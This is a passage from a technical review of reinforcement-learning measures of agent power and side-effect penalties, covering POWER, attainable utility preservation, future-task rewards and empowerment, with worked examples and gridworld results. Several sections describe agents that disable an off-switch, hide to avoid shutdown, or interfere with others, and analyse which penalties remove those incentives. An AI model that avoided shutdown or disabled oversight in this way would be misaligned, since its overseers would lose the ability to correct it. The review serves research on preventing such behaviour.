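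Training may also fail to converge, because F determines the policies and the policies determine the visits that F has to predict. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual convergence proof for value functions does not apply because of this circularity. They suggest checking F by multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them. Neither change affects the optimal policy, so neither should change a correct F.

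Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the visits of the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each task. In small test problems, its errors were about 100,000 times smaller than the original method's, and across ten control environments its average performance on new tasks was 24% higher. But its Q-function assumes that the agent returns to the fixed policy after its first action. Averaging the largest Q-value across tasks would therefore count only the agent's immediate choice and miss options that open up later.

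### Choosing which tasks to sample

The estimate depends on the reward distribution used in training as well as the one used for the average, because the training tasks affect how accurate the network is on the averaged tasks. Forward-backward training uses no recorded rewards but still requires task vectors, so *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "pseudo reward-free".

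Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asks which features give the best average performance under three task distributions. One gives every state-action pair a random Gaussian reward, one rewards a single random goal, and one scatters rewards of random size and sign over several places. The same features are best for all three. For far-sighted agents in deterministic environments, these features capture broad variations in reward across the environment, while for short-sighted agents they capture local differences.

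This suggests that the choice of task distribution matters less than one might expect, but all three distributions depend on the training data, either because they draw goals from it or because they make rewards more variable where data is sparse. The result also holds only approximately, under a strong penalty that keeps policies close to the one that collected the data. POWER requires optimal policies, which may be very different from that policy.

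Ollivier also discusses goals in continuous spaces, where the chance of reaching one exact point is usually zero. A reward of 1 at that point would therefore give every state a value of zero. The solution is to set the reward at goal g to 1/ρ(g), where ρ(g) is the density of the training data at g.

This scaling makes every goal count equally in the average, because the probability of drawing a goal from the data and the size of its reward cancel out. If every goal had a reward of 1, common goals would dominate. But the scaling also makes the estimate unstable when some goals are rare. Suppose room 2 of the two-door junction makes up one thousandth of the data. The corridor's true average at γ = 0.9 is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. About 90% of samples of 100 goals miss room 2 and give an estimate of around 10. If a sample includes room 2 once, the estimate jumps to around 100.

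Sampling tasks evenly causes a different problem in training. Many methods draw the task vector z uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that an agent's achievable behaviors usually differ along only a few of these directions. They prove that the variance in return between policies, averaged over tasks, equals the total variance of the policies' discounted feature sums divided by the number of dimensions d. If the total variance is 1, the average variance is 0.1 with 10 dimensions and 0.01 with 100. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same return on most tasks, and training noise can hide the difference.

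Bendib and colleagues instead take task vectors from the discounted features of recorded trajectories, which improved performance on new tasks by 20% on average. Averaging over these tasks would give a different measure of power, however. Each task vector is the one that gives its recorded trajectory the highest score, so the average would favor the kinds of behavior already in the data.

### Errors in learned values

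The lower bound from a limited set of policies fails when the values are learned, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten doors in a hall all lead to the same room, where the agent must stay. With uniform rewards, the hall's POWER is 1/2. If the estimate for each door has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest estimate averages 0.65. This is almost as high as the POWER of a junction with two different rooms, which is 0.67. The bias is particularly harmful for measuring power because it grows with the number of actions, even if they all lead to the same outcome.

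Training based on Bellman's equation can spread estimation errors, because an overestimate in one state raises the estimates for states that lead to it. For goals not used in training, the network extrapolates, and its estimates can be too high or too low.

A natural check is the Bellman gap, which is how far the learned values are from satisfying Bellman's equation. Ollivier shows that this check can be uninformative. For successor features with random Gaussian or single-goal rewards, the average squared gap depends only on the number of independent features, even though some features lead to much better policies than others.

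A safer method is to run the network's policy on each sampled task and record the rewards it earns. This gives an estimate of the trained agent's suboptimal POWER, and the estimate can exceed true POWER only through sampling error. However, the method requires a simulator or access to the environment, and it may greatly underestimate what a better agent could achieve.

### Estimating influence with similar methods

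Goal-conditioned learning is also related to empowerment. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive a code and try to reach states that reveal it. A model called a discriminator predicts the code from the state, and how well it predicts gives a lower bound on the mutual information between code and state.

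Suppose the code is a goal state and the discriminator uses a fixed Gaussian distribution centered on the agent's current state. Maximizing the bound then means minimizing the squared distance to the goal, which is ordinary goal-conditioned learning. The bound is generally very loose because the discriminator can't adapt, but the fixed reward makes learning stable. Choi and colleagues also let the discriminator learn a separate spread for each dimension. In a test where random forces disturbed movement along one axis, the learned spread was 1.65 on that axis and 0.37 on the undisturbed one. The agent therefore gave more weight to the part of the goal it could control.

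They also propose testing such agents with latent goal reaching, which converts target states into codes, runs the policy for each code and measures how far the agent ends up from the target. Like suboptimal POWER, this measure averages what the agent actually achieves across goals. Performance on this test does not always improve when the information objective does. With 1,000 skills on a simulated humanoid, relabeling past episodes with codes that matched their final states raised the objective from −8.9 to 3.4 and the discriminator's accuracy from 10% to 76%, but it also increased the squared error in reaching target velocities from 0.33 to 1.57.

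*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) estimates influence directly. It trains an assistant to increase a person's effective empowerment, the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state under the policies the person and assistant actually follow. Channel capacity instead uses the best possible policies.

The method learns vectors for future states and for the current situation, with and without the person's action. Contrastive training makes the inner product large for a situation and a future that followed it, and small for mismatched pairs. Subtracting the inner product without the action from the one with it gives the logarithm of the factor by which the action changed that future's probability, plus a constant. Averaging over futures and actions gives their mutual information plus the same constant. The constant does not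 affect which behavior is best for the assistant, but because of it, the raw estimate does not give the person's influence in bits.

Myers and colleagues also connect this quantity to average reward. They assume that the person chooses better actions more often, with a strength β, that the reward distribution treats all states alike and that every state is reachable. For γ close enough to 1, they prove:

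√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Effective empowerment here is a discounted sum over time, and e is about 2.72. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some average reward, but average reward may still be high when effective empowerment is low.

In a gridworld where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way, the method matched an earlier empowerment method with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the earlier method, which did worse than acting at random. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, the new method scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the person's rewards.

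The method requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They also warn that increasing someone's influence can conflict with what that person wants. For example, having a child gives a family fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having one.

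## Attainable utility preservation and its auxiliary Q-functions

Learned value functions can restrain an agent as well as measure what it could do. If the designers of a factory robot forget to mention the equipment in its reward function, the robot may smash a machine that the intended task requires before they notice and correct the mistake. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP) to make such damage less likely. "Attainable utility" is another name for optimal value. Under AUP, the agent works on its assigned task but receives a penalty for actions that change how well it could do other tasks.

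The designers cannot tell the agent to preserve its ability to do the correct task, because they have not yet specified that task. Turner and colleagues instead rely on the agent's abilities to do different tasks rising and falling together. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making any of its products. An agent that preserves its ability to do a variety of tasks will therefore often preserve its ability to do the correct one, even if that task is not among them.

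### How the agent calculates the penalty

AUP requires an action ∅ that does nothing, known as the no-op, and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, which the designers can write by hand or draw at random. The agent learns a Q-function Qᵢ for each auxiliary reward function. To evaluate action a in state s, it compares the action with doing nothing and adds up the absolute differences:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

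Multiplying an auxiliary reward function by ten also multiplies its Q-values by ten, although the task stays the same. The agent therefore divides the penalty by a scaling term, its total auxiliary value if it does nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

It then trains on the task reward R minus the scaled penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The penalty weight λ sets how much task performance the agent gives up to avoid changing its other abilities. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified R.

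The agent can learn all the Q-functions in a single Q-learning loop. After each step, it updates every auxiliary Q-function, then uses the new estimates to update the Q-function for R_AUP. Turner and colleagues prove that this process converges in finite MDPs under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

This version of SCALE requires positive auxiliary rewards, and it corrects for multiplying them by a constant but not for adding one. Adding a positive constant to an auxiliary reward function leaves the differences between Q-values unchanged but increases SCALE, which makes the scaled penalty smaller. Dividing by the penalty of a mild action instead avoids this problem.

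The robot on the landing again serves as an example, with γ = 0.9 and staying put as its no-op. One auxiliary reward function gives 0.8 per step on the landing and 0.3 in the room. Another gives 0.2 on the landing and 0.9 in the room.

| Auxiliary rewards (landing, room) | Q of staying | Q of leaving, door locks | Difference | Q of leaving, door stays unlocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
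| 0.8, 0.3 | 8.00 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 7.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 7.67 | 8.30 | 0.63 | 8.30 | 0.63 |
| Total | 15.67 | | 5.13 | | 1.08 |

The scaled penalty for leaving is 0.33 if the door locks and 0.07 if it doesn't. Under the rewards that favor the landing, the robot can never return to the better place if the door locks, but needs only a short detour if it doesn't. Under the rewards that favor the room, staying delays the move by one step whether or not the door locks. The penalty therefore increases with irreversibility, even though nobody has told the robot which actions are irreversible.

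The robot incurs this penalty only once, on the step when it leaves. On its original task, leaving through the locking door raises its value from 5 to 9.5, so λ would have to exceed about 14 to keep it on the landing. A much smaller λ would be enough if the task gave a single reward of 1, so a suitable weight depends on how the task gives rewards.

### Comparison with a change in POWER

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the list of auxiliary Q-values as an attainable-utility profile. The unscaled penalty is the distance between the profile for acting and the profile for doing nothing. Two profiles can have the same average and still be far apart. If the values for two auxiliary tasks move from (5, 5) to (9, 1), their average stays at 5 but the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8.

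| Profile for doing nothing | Profile for acting | Change in average | AUP penalty | Penalty on decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (9, 1) | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| (5, 5) | (7, 7) | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | (3, 3) | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Over a whole reward distribution, the average of Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) is likewise γ times the difference in average optimal value between the states that the two actions lead to. If every state has the same average reward, this equals γ²/(1 − γ) times the difference in POWER. AUP takes absolute values before averaging, so gains on some tasks cannot cancel losses on others. The average penalty per auxiliary reward function is therefore at least the absolute change in the average Q-value.

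For the robot with independent uniform rewards, leaving through the locking door lowers the average Q-value by 1.35, and the average penalty per auxiliary reward function is 1.65. If the door stays unlocked, the landing and the room have equal POWER and the average change is zero, but the average penalty is still 0.30. A penalty on changes in POWER would let the robot move freely between the two, whereas AUP penalizes it slightly for moving.

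Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that penalizing an agent for reducing its empowerment would also miss some side effects, because the agent could lose access to one state and gain access to another without changing its empowerment. Turner and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to limit side effects by keeping an agent's empowerment low, and object that empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the actions.

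Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable so that its designers remain able to correct it. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to shutdown. An agent that has shut down cannot earn reward on any auxiliary task, so hiding in the factory would raise nearly all of its auxiliary values relative to the no-op. If only decreases were penalized, the agent could hide without penalty.

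*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the comparison with the no-op but averages only the negative changes, on the grounds that only harmful effects deserve a penalty. This lets the agent improve its situation without being penalized, but it no longer protects against the agent avoiding shutdown.

### Baselines and gridworld experiments

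A side-effect penalty compares the results of an agent's actions with a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. An inaction baseline instead uses the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal could collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been destroyed without the robot.

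AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the current state. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the robot has no reason to destroy it.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds:

| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid |
|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner, from which the agent cannot retrieve it |
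| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person |

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, or for rescuing the vase in Offset. Turner and colleagues deducted 2 points from its performance score for a side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. For each trial they drew auxiliary reward functions that assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. By default they used 30 such functions, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67.

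The simplest version, model-free AUP, used Q-learning and the one-step comparison in the formula. This comparison can miss delayed effects. In Correction, the agent has two steps in which to disable the off-switch. If it does nothing first, it can still disable the switch on the next step, and the auxiliary Q-value of doing nothing includes that option. Disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of at most 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250.

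The full version of AUP used a model of the environment to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing until step 9, and to simulate doing nothing throughout. It then compared the auxiliary values at the end of the two simulations. Each of the other variants changed one design choice. Turner and colleagues also tested relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and others that penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under an inaction baseline.

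| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with simulated no-ops | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
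| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures match the arguments for each design choice. The agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back, and agents penalized only for decreases in auxiliary Q-values disabled the off-switch. Ordinary Q-learning passed the last two tests because it had no penalty to avoid.

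These results reflect the baseline and the use of absolute differences more than the use of Q-functions. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two changes. They claim that Q-functions scale better. Relative reachability requires estimates for every pair of states, or 10,000 pairs in an environment with 100 states, while AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary task.

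To pass Correction, the agent must leave the task unfinished, since it can reach the goal only by disabling the switch. In the other gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals SCALE, so the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. At the default setting this reward is 0.33, and above λ = 1 the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

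### Why random auxiliary rewards were enough

Thirty random reward functions are very few compared with all the rules designers might want to impose, and Turner and colleagues found that five were enough in Options. They conclude that optimal values for different tasks are correlated, because otherwise the agent would need an enormous number of random reward functions before one happened to resemble "avoid side effects".

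A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a careless push cuts off half of the places where a far-sighted agent could stay. A random reward function loses value if its best place is one of those lost, which happens half the time. The chance that five independent reward functions all keep their best place is 1/32, or about 3%.

With uniformly random rewards, cutting the number of available places from 100 to 50 lowers the average best reward only from 0.990 to 0.980. Random rewards may therefore detect a side effect reliably but penalize it very little if many good alternatives remain.

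When the discount rate γ is low, auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent receives a substantial penalty for ordinary movement. Performance in Options was best around γ = 0.996 and declined as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary Q-functions became harder to learn.

### SafeLife and a single auxiliary reward

The gridworlds have only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead uses SafeLife, a game that adapts Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. SafeLife has billions of states and generates its levels at random.

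The agent earns reward for creating gray cells in marked places or for removing red cells, depending on the task. Green cells don't affect the reward. To score side effects, the experimenters compare the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

Assigning an independent random reward to each of billions of states would make the auxiliary Q-function impractical to learn. Turner and colleagues instead used observations from 100,000 random steps to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed each observation into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. They trained a Q-network on this reward for a million steps, then trained the agent on its task for another 3.9 million steps while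 raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of AUP averages the differences over the auxiliary set and omits SCALE.

They compared the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty:

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easy levels | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells, easy levels | About 75% | About the same |
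| Create gray cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Create gray cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its initial value protected green cells better than AUP on two of the three static tasks, but the agent consistently earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned none. This penalty is the same for moving a crate as for wedging it in a corner.

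Turner and colleagues prove that AUP charges little for actions the agent can easily undo. If an agent can travel between two states with certainty in at most k steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no optimal value differs between the states by more than

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

At the discount rate of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this difference is 1 for states one step apart and 8.8 for states ten steps apart. The largest possible difference is 33.3.

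The reason a single auxiliary reward worked so well is less clear. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers optimal value for most reward functions, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. That could explain why one is enough, but not why four or eight gave worse results, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. Rewards from autoencoders with more dimensions were also harder to learn, which may have made their Q-values less accurate. A random weighted sum of the observation, with no autoencoder, cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells but did little in two of the others.

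The AUP agent's higher reward in two tasks is also puzzling, since a penalty should not help an agent that already acts optimally. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided learning, as the AUP agent also learned faster than PPO once its task training began.

Default AUP reduced side effects less in a later sweep over settings on the easy gray-cell task than in the first comparison. In the sweep, it earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of PPO's side effects. Results also depended on which random levels the agent received, and the main comparison evaluated agents on the levels they had trained on. In the sweep, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO when every episode used a new level. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

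### Rewarding ability on future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues start from a different question: why do side effects matter at all? Their answer is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. An agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box cannot later put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reward the agent directly for its ability to do possible future tasks:

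r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ*(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is the probability that the current task stops in state s, which is 1 if s ends the task and 1 − γ otherwise. Each future task gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches its goal state, and then ends. In a deterministic environment, the task's optimal value is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to the goal. If every state is equally likely to be the next goal, the agent receives a reward for its average optimal value over goals, which is closely related to POWER.

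An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This fails if the task itself is irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette loses the whole reward when it breaks the first egg, so it gets no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. The future-task reward penalizes the fire more than the broken eggs because the fire rules out many more goals.

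Rewarding ability can also encourage the agent to meddle. In a gridworld called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent cannot do any future task that involves it, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive and define it using a baseline policy, which represents what the agent does by default. They set the current task's reward to zero, leaving only the auxiliary reward. An interference incentive exists if some other policy then gets more reward than the baseline policy from the initial state.

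Their simplest example has two states. By default the agent moves from state 0 to state 1 and cannot return, but it can choose to remain in state 0, from which it can reach either goal. Remaining there earns more auxiliary reward if

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

At γ = 0.99, the agent has an incentive to interfere unless state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as state 0 to be the next goal.

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the initial state for as many steps as the real agent has taken. Both agents then pursue the same future goal, and the task pays only once both have arrived. In a deterministic environment its value becomes the smaller of the two agents' values:

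Vᵢ*(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ*(s), Vᵢ*(s′))

Here s is the real agent's state and s′ is the reference agent's. The real agent gets no credit for abilities it would have lost by default, and it can always get the maximum auxiliary reward by following the baseline policy. Interfering therefore cannot increase this reward.

They tested the method by counting interference in Sushi and side effects in four other gridworlds. In Vase, the shortest path runs through a vase. In Box, the agent must move a box without pushing it into a corner. In the coin gridworlds, it must collect coins without pushing boxes into places it cannot retrieve them from. The learned versions used a universal value function approximator.

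| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

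The exact method with a baseline avoided every side effect in the gridworlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory in the one with three coins. The learned version could run in that gridworld but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without an auxiliary reward.

In the deterministic case, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, discouraging losses of ability but not gains. If the reference agent would be shut down and unable to reach any goal, the real agent earns no auxiliary reward whether or not it shuts down, so the auxiliary reward does not offset the task reward it could earn by staying on.

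### What the choice of baseline leaves out

AUP and the future-task reward both use doing nothing as a baseline. AUP restarts the comparison at every step, while Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline policy from the beginning of the episode. They illustrate the difference with an agent that must leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

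With simulated no-ops, AUP penalizes the agent when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts that the vase will break. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase would still break, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door would not remove the first penalty. A baseline that starts inside the house, and in which the agent never opens the door, gives the agent a reason to close it.

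That baseline also brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of just for rescuing it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also lead it to ignore later side effects. They add that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that designers still need a baseline that lets agents clean up after themselves without undoing the purpose of the task.

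Doing nothing can also be dangerous. As Lindner and colleagues point out, a self-driving car that stops controlling itself on a highway will probably crash. Steering safely changes nearly all of the car's attainable values relative to a crash, so AUP would penalize it heavily. Designers could compare actions to a safe default policy instead of to inaction, but they would first have to create one.

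Chaotic environments pose a different difficulty. If almost any movement eventually changes the weather, it also makes the future differ from the one in which the agent did nothing. A strong penalty may then stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may allow harmful effects along with harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

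Random events complicate the future-task baseline as well. Suppose a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone when they are going to break the vase, and to avoid breaking it when they are not. This requires comparing the agent's actions with what the person would have done in that case, not with an average over possibilities. A simulator can replay the same random events, but they know of no clear way to make this comparison outside a simulator.

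### Choosing the weight and the auxiliary tasks

Overman and Bayati list three limits of the original AUP. It requires optimal Q-functions for the auxiliary tasks, offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. They propose adjusting λ during deployment:

λ at the next step = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures how bad the last outcome was on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the highest acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which matches the target of one harmful action in twenty. The rule depends on someone observing the harm, so it controls how often mistakes happen but cannot prevent an irreversible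 first mistake.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the trade-off by ranking several objectives, with an AUP-style penalty above the ordinary task. The agent considers its task only when choosing among actions that do equally well on every higher-ranked objective, so a large task reward cannot outweigh the penalty.

All of these methods require designers to choose the auxiliary set. Lindner and colleagues note that with AUP and the future-task reward, someone must still specify which tasks the agent might do later. Turner and colleagues suggest that a few relevant tasks may work well. If designers first train an agent to handle vases, clean and operate equipment, they can reuse those Q-functions as auxiliary ones when they give it a more ambitious task. AUP would then penalize the agent for breaking vases, making messes or damaging equipment without a separate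 rule for each.

Even a good auxiliary set measures only what the agent could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. If an agent pollutes a river it will never use, its auxiliary values may not change, however much the pollution harms people downstream.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, protect other agents' values instead. When the acting agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an additional reward based on how well others could do from there:

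α₂ × γ × Σ P(V) × V(s′), summed over possible value functions V

P(V) is the probability of each value function, and the "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to others. The basic form of this reward encourages the agent to help others as well as to avoid harming them. To stop rewarding help, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and the value of the initial state. Another version uses only the value function with the lowest value in s′, which guards against rare disasters. They also consider agents that act at the same time. An agent that carries a tool long after using it loses none of its own abilities, but it prevents others from working. Including the others' returns in its reward gives it a reason to put the tool back, but requires the designers to estimate what the others value.

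## Empowerment as the capacity of the channel from actions to future states

POWER and attainable utility preservation both require someone to choose a set of tasks, but empowerment does not. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) looks for a quantity that could guide any organism in any situation. One of its examples is the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players saw the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. Similarly, a bacterium surrounded by sugar survives longer and can travel to more places, and a person with money has more options.

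Counting the available actions is too crude, however. Several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as messages that travel through a noisy channel to its own sensors. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′), over all distributions p(A)

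Here A is a sequence of n actions that starts in s, and S′ is what the agent senses after the last one. Empowerment is zero if nothing the agent does affects what it will sense.

The definition uses sensors because Klyubin and colleagues count only control that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the effect. Salge and colleagues give a similar example of a gridworld with a box that the agent can push. The agent's empowerment is the same everywhere if it senses only its own position, but if it also senses the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, where it can produce more outcomes that it can tell apart. In the examples below, the agent observes the whole state, so S′ is the state it ends up in.

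### Deterministic environments

Suppose each action sequence leads to exactly one state, and K different states are reachable in n steps. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the final state, so H(S′|A) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(S′). Because the logarithm is concave, this entropy is at most log₂ K:

H(S′) = Σ p(s′) log₂(1/p(s′)) ≤ log₂ Σ p(s′) × 1/p(s′) = log₂ K

The two sides are equal when all K states are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence that leads to each state and choosing among those K sequences with equal probability. Empowerment in a deterministic environment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

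At a junction with N doors, empowerment is log₂ N bits at every horizon, which is 1 bit for two doors and 3.32 bits for ten. Inside a room, empowerment is zero.

Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but many end in the same cell. Five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, or 46 cells. Cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covers only five steps. Salge and colleagues note that this relationship cannot hold in general, because the environment may be completely different beyond the horizon.

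### Why capacity and not uniform actions

The mutual information can understate the agent's influence if we assume, to simplify the calculation, that the agent picks every action with equal probability. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only a little over 0.05 nats, almost the same as if the agent had no influence. The capacity is log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

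The problem gets worse with longer sequences. The robot on the landing can stay or go through the door that locks behind it. Of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n actions, only the one where it stays every time keeps it on the landing, and the rest end in the room. The mutual information under uniform actions falls from 1 bit for one step to 0.20 bits for five, while the capacity stays at 1 bit. Jung and colleagues found the same pattern in a small environment with an absorbing state.

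### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When actions have random results, there is usually no simple formula for capacity. The standard method for a finite number of actions and states is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess for p(a) and repeatedly improves it:

1. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall: p(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a).
2. Score each action by how much its outcomes differ from the overall ones: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂[p(s′|a)/p(s′)].
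3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power of d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The score is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) shows that mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by p(a). The third step therefore makes an action more likely if its outcomes are more distinctive than average.

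Suppose a robot is at a junction with two doors. Door 1 always leads to room 1, while door 2 leads to room 2 half the time and room 1 the other half. At the start, the robot is equally likely to choose either door, so it ends up in room 1 with probability 0.75 and in room 2 with probability 0.25. The score of door 1 is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. The score of door 2 is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208. The first update therefore shifts some probability from door 2 to door 1.

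| Updates | Probability of door 2 | Score of door 1 | Score of door 2 | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In the limit the scores are equal, so shifting probability toward either door would not help. The robot's empowerment is 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if both doors worked.

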